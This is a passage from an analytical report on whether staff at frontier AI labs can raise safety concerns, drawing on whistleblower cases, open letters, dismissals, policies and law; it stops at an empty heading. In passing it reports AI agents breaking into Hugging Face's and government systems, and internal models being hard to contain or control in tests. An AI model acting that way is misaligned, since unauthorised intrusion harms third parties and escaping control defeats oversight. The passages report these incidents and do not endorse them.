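AIWI has also collected more than 70 cases of people at AI and technology companies who did speak out. It had published 22 of them by March 2026, six with names and 16 without. The table covers the named cases.

| Who spoke out | Company | Concern | First step, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | Internal |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Suppression of research on language models' risks | Internal |
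| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Safety of the Autopilot driving system | Internal |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexual output from an image generator | Internal |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Algorithms that spread harmful content | External |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and others | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Suppression of knowledge about AI risks | External |

Four of the six cases began inside the company, although AIWI's announcement of the collection implies that all six did. Only the last case is mainly about the speculative risks of advanced AI.

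*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Half of these people first reported inside their organization and half outside it, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. The difference from AIWI's four out of six could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for a sample of six runs from 22% to 96%. Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggest that more than half of whistleblowers start internally, since about three-quarters of those who received its whistleblower awards had first tried to solve the problem inside their organization.

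Beri and Baker also examined why people hesitated. Fear of retaliation was a factor in 13 of the 18 cases with enough information to judge, and doubt that anyone would act was a factor in 12 of 17. Doubt was about as common as fear, which suggests that blacklisting and equity, the Movchan poll's most publicized reasons, may only partly explain the hesitation at AI companies.

Journalists reported AIWI's 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children when users asked for them.

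These totals are as hard to interpret as a hospital's count of incident reports. OpenAI may have more problems than its competitors, more staff willing to talk, or more reporters asking questions. AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosures are now far more common than named ones, but the balance also depends on which of the 70 cases it chose to publish. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, probably because lists of famous whistleblowers rarely include anonymous people. AIWI relied on public information and did not ask the companies for their side.

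Neither collection can show how many people stayed silent. A collection of 22 employees who spoke out would look the same whether 30 employees had serious concerns, in which case most spoke, or 2,200 did, in which case 99% kept quiet. The collections also cannot show why some people spoke up and others did not. If 70% of whistleblowers feared retaliation, one would still need to know how many of their silent colleagues did. A figure of 70% would suggest that fear had no effect, while 95% would suggest that it discouraged people from speaking. Beri and Baker tried to record what silent colleagues did, but the information was too sparse and imprecise to release.

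The collections also make internal channels look worse than they are. If staff at a lab raised 100 concerns with their managers, who resolved 95 of them, the employees who raised the other five might go to the press. A researcher who studied only those public cases would find that internal reporting had failed every time. AIWI found that people usually went outside after internal channels failed, but one would expect this even at a lab that handles most concerns well.

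### Open letters

In June 2024, thirteen people signed a public letter, "A Right to Warn," which accused AI companies of retaliating against employees who spoke out about safety. *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes all thirteen as former OpenAI employees, but AIWI's list of signatories includes two people from Google DeepMind. AIWI names seven of the signatories and lists only one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, as a current rather than former employee.

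Two years later, a much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier." A copy of the signatory list from July 28, the day the letter came out, had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Fortune (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,300 by September.

The two letters ask for different things. The 2024 signatories accused their industry of silencing people. The 2026 letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It blames competition between companies and countries and does not accuse any lab of wrongdoing.

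Staff who signed the letter were also agreeing with leaders in their field, since the signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. A junior engineer who adds her name below theirs takes a much smaller risk than one who tells them in a launch review that their model isn't ready. The letter is therefore strong evidence that concern about the pace of AI is common and respectable at these labs, but only weak evidence that staff can safely contradict their leaders.

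Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names. They may have worried more about future employers, public attention or online abuse than about their own managers. Many of those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter rather than kept quiet about a concern.

In another letter from 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their own leaders to "continue to refuse" to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The letter was more supportive than challenging, in Burris's terms, because the employees were asking their leaders to maintain an existing position.

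Harsher criticism from named individuals has often come from people who were leaving or had already left. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and resigned in September, publicly warning about the danger of AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had more than 115 million views and that he had left before any of his equity vested. 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, published an essay in October that criticized the company's culture and called for safety measures like those for nuclear technology. A few prominent resignations cannot show how former employees in general feel, because those who leave without complaint don't make the news.

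### Disputes over unreleased models

The best recent evidence about current staff comes from anonymous sources. *Scoop*, an Axios report of November 24 (Mills, 2026), cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. They said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

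OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Its spokesperson added that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

The report shows that staff discuss fundamental questions with each other, including whether their employer should continue its main business. This contrasts with the silence described in the Movchan poll. But several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Mills does not make clear whether they had told the executives this. If they had, and saw no change, their problem is futility. If they had told only each other and a reporter,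 the problem may be fear or the voice bystander effect.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small number compared with the workforce of two large companies, and some of the sources were outside those companies. The sources also had something they wanted the public to know. The phrase "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it.

The letters and the report together suggest that what current staff say depends on whether they are named. When they are, they mostly express worries that their leaders share. For example, when Anthropic's alignment lead warned in September that AI development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, he was quoting an essay by the company's chief executive. The employees who criticized executives to Mills did so anonymously. This pattern could mean that open disagreement with leaders still feels risky, but it could also result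 from confidentiality rules, which usually prevent employees from discussing unreleased models in public.

### What happens after someone speaks

AIWI reports that all six of its named cases had an impact on the company involved. However, it counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and a case that drew no scrutiny would probably not have been included. The more specific effects varied. Google ended the search engine project after Poulson and other employees objected. Microsoft updated some safety features of its image generator but did not withdraw it. Krupski's reports contributed to Tesla's recall of two million vehicles. Kokotajlo's case is often linked to California's law protecting AI whistleblowers, but AIWI acknowledges that the direct connection is unknown.

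Outcomes varied for the people who spoke out. Three of the six people AIWI covers founded organizations, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. In Beri and Baker's sample, 57% to 67% suffered retaliation, and speaking out harmed the careers of 43% to 57% but helped those of 17% to 30%. Famous cases may have more extreme outcomes, both good and bad, than ordinary ones.

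It is harder to tell whether concerns raised inside a frontier lab change its decisions. 630 KHOW reports that OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns in 2026 and that Anthropic delayed training. Either company might have done so because an engineer objected, a test gave a bad result, or executives were already worried. The effect of the letter "Pacing the Frontier" is also hard to determine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the letter's release that he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He may already have held that view, since his chief scientist had signed the letter.

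To measure the effect of raising concerns internally, a researcher would need to know what managers planned before someone objected and what they did afterwards. No lab publishes such records. Staff may most often speak up in cases like an engineer telling her manager about a flawed test and seeing it fixed the same week, and almost none of the public evidence would include these cases.

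## How do hierarchy, pay and launch schedules at AI labs affect speaking up?

Lab employees weigh the same things as other employees before they raise a concern, but their jobs change what they could gain or lose. As in the earlier calculation, they compare the chance of a fix (p) times its value to them (b) with the chance of a bad reaction (q) times how much it would hurt them (c). The table shows how five features of the labs might affect this calculation.

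| Feature | Likely effect | Closest finding from other workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and gag clauses | Raise c | Some office workers stayed silent for fear of losing their job or a promotion |
| Dismissal of critics | Raises q | Employees judge the danger by what happens to colleagues |
| Launch deadlines | Lower p and leave less time to notice problems | Airline crews gave operational pressure as a main reason for silence |
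| Differences in prestige | Lower p and raise q for junior staff | Hospital staff in lower-status professions felt less safe |
| Shared mission | Raises or lowers b | Employees who felt obliged to improve things made more suggestions |

None of these findings comes from AI labs, so applying them there is an inference. The direct evidence is a few public disputes, and in most of these the two sides disagree about what happened.

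### Equity and gag clauses

Frontier labs pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights in the company. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed "A Right to Warn," refused, although the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

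Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it to. Within about a week, the company dropped the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the term was mutual. The threat of losing equity could still have kept people quiet, because the company would never have to act on it if everyone who valued their shares signed and stayed silent.

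Unvested equity can discourage current staff too. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested equity, and objecting to a launch would raise her chance of dismissal by one percentage point. Objecting would then cost her $20,000 on average, compared with $500 if she had $50,000 unvested. However, an engineer who has already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can afford to lose her job. Fear of losing equity came up often in the Movchan poll, but nobody has tested whether lab staff with more money at stake speak less freely.

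The Washington Post reported on November 3, 2026 that Google DeepMind researchers in Britain were protesting a contract clause, which staff accept when they join, that bans them from criticizing Google for life. They noticed the clause after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military work and ignored it. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Liguori says she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different."

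A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the clause to former employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google has also removed the lifetime ban from new contracts, and points out that staff can report safety concerns internally. It has not changed the old contracts, which is what the protesters want. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one of them: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google may not have got around to rewriting the old contracts. But an employee with only one executive's spoken assurance may still fear a lawsuit, since a later executive could take a different view.

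In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 already bars employers from using such clauses to prevent a "protected disclosure," even after the worker has left. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a danger to health or safety, or one of a few other kinds of wrongdoing. The conditions are stricter for talking to a journalist than for telling the employer or a regulator. Normally the worker must have raised the matter with one of them first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

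The law therefore leaves much public criticism unprotected. A former employee who writes that Google cares too little about safety is giving an opinion, which probably doesn't qualify for protection on its own. Speculative concerns may not qualify either, because the law covers future danger only if it is "likely." In *Kraus v Penson* (2004), which concerned a different kind of wrongdoing, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. An engineer who sees a 2% chance of disaster could argue that this chance is itself a danger, but she might lose.

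These clauses restrict what people say in public but don't stop anyone from objecting in a launch review. They could still weaken internal warnings, since a manager has less reason to act on a concern that the employee can't raise elsewhere.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a breach in which its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, an independent evaluator, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

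The three published a letter on October 8 denying misconduct. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. According to the letter, Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

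OpenAI told reporters it had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) also quotes an internal memo from a research leader, who praised the three fired researchers and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not named the policies they allegedly broke or the information they allegedly mishandled, and no outside review has become public.

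All three had posted about safety or the pace of AI in September. How strongly this suggests retaliation depends on how many of their colleagues had done the same. If 80% of the safety team had, there would be a 51% chance (0.8³) that three people dismissed for unrelated reasons had all posted such things. If only 20% had, the chance would be under 1%. The true share is unknown, but so many OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July that public concern was not unusual there.

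Both sides may also have acted in good faith. The researchers wrote that internal policies on the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time." For example, an auditor might ask a researcher why a monitor missed an attack, and the researcher might send a diagram of the monitor because the auditor can't judge the answer without it. The researcher would see this as the cooperation his employer promised, while the security team would see an unapproved disclosure of a design that attackers or competitors could use. Evidence of a safety problem is more likely to be sensitive when the problem is more serious, so the people with the most important concerns run the greatest risk of breaking a secrecy rule.

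Secrecy also makes it hard for a company to reassure everyone else, because it may be unable to prove misconduct without revealing the information it wants to protect or private details about the people involved. Their colleagues know only that three critics were dismissed. Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why." If colleagues believe her, the dismissals could discourage speaking up even if OpenAI was right to make them.

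Two earlier cases fit the same pattern. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner links his firing to his memo about the company's security, but thezvi stresses in *OpenAI #8* that this is only his side of the story. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false." Outsiders cannot tell whether any of these stated reasons is a pretext, because employees who criticize their employer sometimes do break rules, but the employer can also look harder for violations by them.

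### Launch pressure

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," as The Next Web recounts. He had spoken up at work before he resigned, disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time," according to Fortune (2024). His problem was closer to futility than fear, since he had the standing to object but could not change the company's direction.

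Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that they didn't yet know when future models would be safe enough to release. They said it was "ok if that pushes out release timelines." Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Leike's team had disbanded and that OpenAI was spreading the team's work across the company.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches and resigned in 2026, describes a different obstacle, lack of time. In his October essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he considers whether he should have stayed to push for change. He writes that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes." If this was the main obstacle, making staff feel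 safer would have achieved little, because they would still have lacked the time to work out what to say.

Robinson's larger complaint is that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing models and then fixing the problems that appear. He argues that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He also writes that he never met a colleague with experience in keeping airplanes safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. Altman has long argued that early public use is the best way to find and correct a model's flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That is a good argument when failures are small and reversible, but Robinson thinks that is ceasing to be true.

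Warnings may also be harder to give at a company that expects to fix problems after release. An engineer who wants to delay a launch there has to explain why her problem can't wait, much as the Challenger engineers had to prove that the shuttle was not ready.

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had just done both. In late September, it called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's safety standards, 630 KHOW reports. The company also paused training of its most advanced models until it had better safeguards.

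The decision shows that safety concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI even under heavy competition. But it followed incidents in which the company's agents had broken into government websites, so it doesn't show how leaders would have responded to a warning alone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that in the same week, the New York Times reported that executives had "brushed aside employees' warnings."

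Delays can be demoralizing, whatever their cause. In August, Fortune (2026) cited three current DeepMind employees and one former employee who described late models, departures and a fight over defense contracts. Insiders wondered whether Google had "lost its way in the AI race." When morale is that low, an engineer who proposes another month of testing is asking her colleagues to accept more delay, which they already see as failure.

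### Flat titles and steep prestige

Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the same title, "member of technical staff," whether they are new hires or invented a widely used method. Their colleagues still know who is famous and who talks to the chief executive. A new researcher may hesitate to question someone whose papers she studied at university.

Research on hospitals and cockpits makes it plausible that hierarchy affects speaking up at AI labs, but there is almost no direct evidence. The Institute for Classical Dialogue has asked junior staff at AI safety organizations to complete a survey on the question, but it published no results with that request. Its claim that rank is the strongest predictor of speaking up also goes beyond the research, since some hospital studies found no clear effect of rank.

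The best-documented case concerns access to leaders. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wanted Google to refuse a Pentagon contract that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he wrote a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later, Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

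Turner was able to reach the chief executive, which a researcher at many companies could not have done, but received neither a decision nor an explanation. Google's leaders may have read the proposal and had good reasons to reject it, but a colleague who saw Turner get no answer would probably still lower her own estimate of p. Over 600 Google employees, including Liguori, also signed a petition against the deal, without success.

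Turner had lunch with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and hoped Dean would threaten to resign. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal, although this is a guess. If Turner is right, prestige can strengthen a warning as well as suppress one, because a lab cannot easily ignore someone it is afraid to lose. A junior researcher might do better to persuade a famous colleague than to write to the chief executive.

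Access also depends on where a safety team is placed in the company. Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, critics fear the team will lose access and independence. OpenAI, by contrast, has merged safety work into research. A safety team inside research should hear about problems earlier, but it may answer to managers who want to finish the model. Neither company has published evidence on which arrangement brings more warnings to its leaders.

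### Mission and rivals

Many people join these labs because they think advanced AI is dangerous and want to help make it safe. They place a high value on fixing the problem (b), which gives them a strong reason to speak up. Former OpenAI employees wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that they had joined to ensure the safety of the company's systems. Fortune reports that another group told a court the company had betrayed the mission that attracted them. Both groups had already left when they spoke, so their statements don't show that people who join for safety reasons object more often at work.

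Belief in the mission can also keep employees quiet. An employee who thinks a careless rival will win unless her lab moves fast may see even a justified delay as dangerous.

Suppose two labs are racing and only the winner's model matters. A researcher's lab has a 70% chance of winning with a model that has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The rival's model has a 5% chance of causing one, so the overall risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5%, or 2.9%. An extra month of testing would halve the risk from her lab's model to 1%, but would give the rival time to catch up.

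| Rival's chance of winning after the delay | Overall risk | Is the delay worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.2% | Yes |
| 40% | 2.6% | Yes |
| 60% | 3.4% | No |

The argument from rivalry can therefore be correct, depending on how much ground the lab would lose and how careless the rival is. Employees at the rival lab may believe the same about her lab, and then both labs skip the extra month and both models stay riskier than necessary.

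Employees can also interpret a company's appeals to its mission differently. After an economist left OpenAI and accused it of suppressing research, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company was not just a research institution but "an actor in the world" that should "take agency for the outcomes." eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* also reports OpenAI's denial that it suppresses research. Employees could take Kwon's message as encouragement to fix the harms they find or as advice not to publish findings that embarrass the company.

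No study has compared how often employees raise concerns when they believe strongly in their lab's mission and when they believe in it weakly. The effect of commitment may depend on what it would take to fix the problem. A committed employee has good reason to report a flaw that the team can fix quickly, but more reason to dismiss her own concern if the only remedy is a delay that lets a rival launch first.

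## Which speak-up practices could carry over to AI research teams?

Most of the speak-up practices that researchers have tested come from cockpits and operating rooms, and five differences between those settings and AI labs affect how well the practices would carry over.

One difference between a cockpit and a research team is how much time people have to speak up. A first officer may have seconds to object, while a researcher who doubts a test result usually has days. She can check the logs, consult a colleague and write the problem down, so she needs less courage to raise it. But she can also put off an awkward conversation until the plan is hard to change.

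Airline pilots also learn the same procedures for challenging each other, while AI lab staff come from universities, startups and other technology companies and have no common training in this.

Pilots work within limits that their airline and its regulator have agreed, such as a minimum fuel reserve, whereas AI labs write their own limits and can change them. Five versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing risks from its models, took effect between February 24 and July 8, according to the policy's latest text and the update log from Anthropic (2026). Most of the later changes were small. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade AI companies, concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a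 model approaches a danger limit.

No American regulator approves AI models before release as the FAA approves aircraft. The government can still intervene, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. But the department used export controls, and a researcher can't expect it to settle an argument about a test.

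Finally, a captain can abandon a takeoff himself, but the manager a lab researcher challenges often cannot stop a launch and has to pass the concern to someone who hears it secondhand. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' agreement.

### Five practices and what they need

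| Practice | What it needs | Do labs have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders invite dissent and speak last | A leader who has not yet decided | Unknown, and probably varies by leader |
| Graded assertiveness in launch reviews | Shared training and a launch date that can move | No sign of the training; dates sometimes move |
| A named person who may halt a launch | Authority that executives cannot override | Not at OpenAI; unclear at Google DeepMind |
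| A written answer to every concern | Someone with the expertise and time to reply | Partly |
| Regular climate surveys | Anonymity, and managers who act on the results | No public results |

Inviting dissent takes almost no effort, and the surgical simulation with medical students suggests that it can make a big difference. None of the studies described earlier tested whether the leader should speak last, but once the head of research has said that the model looks ready, anyone who describes a problem also has to contradict her. She could instead ask each team for its biggest doubt before giving her own view. If she has already promised customers a date, though, staff will learn that their doubts came too late to matter, and may not offer any next time.

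### A doubtful result two days before launch

Pilots learn graded assertiveness, a fixed sequence of increasingly direct challenges. To judge how it might work in an AI lab, suppose it is Tuesday and the lab plans to launch a model on Thursday. According to the draft safety report, the model failed all 50 attempts to break into a simulated company network. An evaluation researcher discovers that software the model needed had crashed during 30 of those attempts, so only the other 20 failures are evidence about the model's ability.

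If the model could break in on one attempt in ten, it would have a 0.5% chance of failing 50 times in a row (0.9⁵⁰) but a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.9²⁰). The lab's written rule requires this chance to be below 5%, so the result no longer passes. Repeating the 30 attempts would take three days.

| Step | What the researcher says | Answer if the date can move | Answer if the date is fixed |
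|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | "How many of the 50 attempts ran properly?" | "I'm not sure. Let's check the logs." | "All of them, as far as I know." |
| Alert | "Thirty crashed. With only 20 left, the result fails our 5% rule." | "Then we can't use it yet." | "Good catch. We'll add a footnote." |
| Challenge | "It isn't safe to launch on this result. We need to repeat the 30 attempts first." | "Agreed. We'll decide on Friday, when they finish." | "We'll repeat them after the launch." |
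| Halt | "Then I'm asking the safety lead to halt the launch." | | "She can advise us, but we launch on Thursday." |

Nobody in the last column is rude to the researcher, so she may leave the meeting feeling safe and might even give her team a high score on Edmondson's scale. But nobody who answers her deals with the problem, and unlike a first officer, she has no controls to take over. More assertiveness training would not help her, because she has already said exactly what is wrong and what to do about it.

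Leaders who cannot move the date may still be able to change what they launch. They could release the model without network access, or only to a few vetted customers, until the repeat attempts finish. So the researcher should propose a limited launch as well as a delay.

### Halting a launch and answering concerns

The researcher's last step works only if the safety lead can stop the launch. Suppose a short delay costs $3 million, and releasing a model that can break into networks would do $100 million of harm. If the delay would certainly reveal the problem, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a problem is above 3%. Halting at a 5% chance is therefore a good decision, even though 19 out of 20 such halts will be unnecessary. Executives need to accept this before the first halt, and they should not tie the safety lead's pay to meeting launch dates.

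Anthropic says it remains free to pause development whenever it considers that appropriate, but a researcher can't tell from this statement whom to contact about a pause. The power to halt should also cover internal use, since staff may rely on a model for weeks before its public release. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is widely used within the company.

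Answering every concern in writing helps address the belief that speaking up is futile, because it shows the person who spoke up that somebody considered the problem. A useful answer includes what the lab checked, who made the decision and what evidence would change it. A reply such as "We have noted your feedback" would satisfy the rule but teach staff that raising concerns is pointless. Good answers take experts' time, so a lab that receives many concerns would need the brief first check described earlier.

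For workplace climate surveys, the Future of Life Institute suggests a benchmark of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence on nine companies includes no such survey results. The benchmark is also too easy to meet. England's NHS would meet it for concerns about unsafe clinical practice, even though only just over half of its staff trusted their organization to address them. A lab should therefore ask staff whether they think raising a concern would make a difference, as well as whether they are afraid to raise it.

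### What the labs say they do

In January 2026 OpenAI published a revised *Raising Concerns Policy*, which defines a safety concern as any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. This definition is broad enough to include speculative concerns. OpenAI prefers staff to start with ordinary discussion, but they can also go to its Compliance team or use a hotline that has accepted anonymous reports since April 2024.

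Compliance then consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may leave the decision with those people or refer the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. For reports of misconduct, OpenAI aims to send an acknowledgment within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no such targets for safety concerns. The researcher in the example could therefore report her doubt on Tuesday and hear nothing until after Thursday's launch, without anyone breaking the policy.

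OpenAI also promises not to punish staff who report concerns to government bodies. It makes no similar promise for reports to independent evaluators such as METR, and it lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A researcher who works with an outside evaluator therefore needs clear written permission for what she shares, as the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals shows.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab has published. By AIWI's count, the policy at least partly follows eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version. But it gives staff no way to appeal, and AIWI warns that American employees may be unable to enforce in court any promises that go beyond their existing legal rights.

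Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its models, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. As AIWI points out, Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only such breaches. A separate, unpublished internal policy covers other misconduct. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help someone who isn't sure enough to make a report. But someone worried about a danger the rules do not cover may have to use the forum or speak to a manager.

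Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own and relies on Google's Code of Conduct, which lists people staff can approach and forbids retaliation. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey of companies, Google DeepMind skipped the whistleblowing questions, saying that nothing had changed since the previous year.

*AI labs' internal channels*, AIWI's review of disclosures by seven frontier labs, found that the labs differ widely in which concerns they cover, how they protect staff and how independent their reviews are. The Future of Life Institute scored policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and companies' answers to its survey. The table compares its 2026 scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

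| Company | Overall, November 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Investigation process, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gaps between the top three are too small to rank them. OpenAI received no points in 2026 for letting investigators correspond with people who report anonymously, although its policy allows it. It received full points for prompt acknowledgment and feedback, which the policy promises only for reports of misconduct. Correcting both scores to reflect how the policy treats safety concerns would lower OpenAI's overall score to about 4.8. A company also gets zero for anything it doesn't disclose, so the scores partly measure openness.

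A published policy does not show that staff feel safe speaking up. Meta's score more than doubled between the two editions, but the Future of Life Institute also reports that a former Meta director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks a non-disparagement agreement. Meta sought the ruling after she published a critical memoir. Staff who follow the case may learn more about the risks of speaking up from it than from any policy. Transformer reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign on internal reporting channels.

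Better evidence would include how many concerns staff raised, what the company did about them and whether the staff who raised them still work there. None of the nine companies received points for measuring how well its system works. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so labs could do this too. AIWI also describes a former insider who said that managers automatically learned who had taken the company's whistleblowing training. The number of people who completed that training would be weak evidence of whether they trusted it.

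### What the law requires

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's older whistleblower law protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who tell the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act.

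Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. AIWI lists further duties, including quarterly reports to officers and directors and a yearly notice to staff about their rights. The protection covers employees whose work involves critical safety risks, so it may leave out an engineer on a product team. A future disaster with a 2% chance of happening might also be too uncertain to count as a specific and substantial danger.

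The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* (2026) gives August 2026 as the start date. EU rules require employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

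Neither law requires a lab to delay a launch because an employee objects. Both also allow weeks or months for a response, so they would not help the researcher who has two days.

### A test a lab could run

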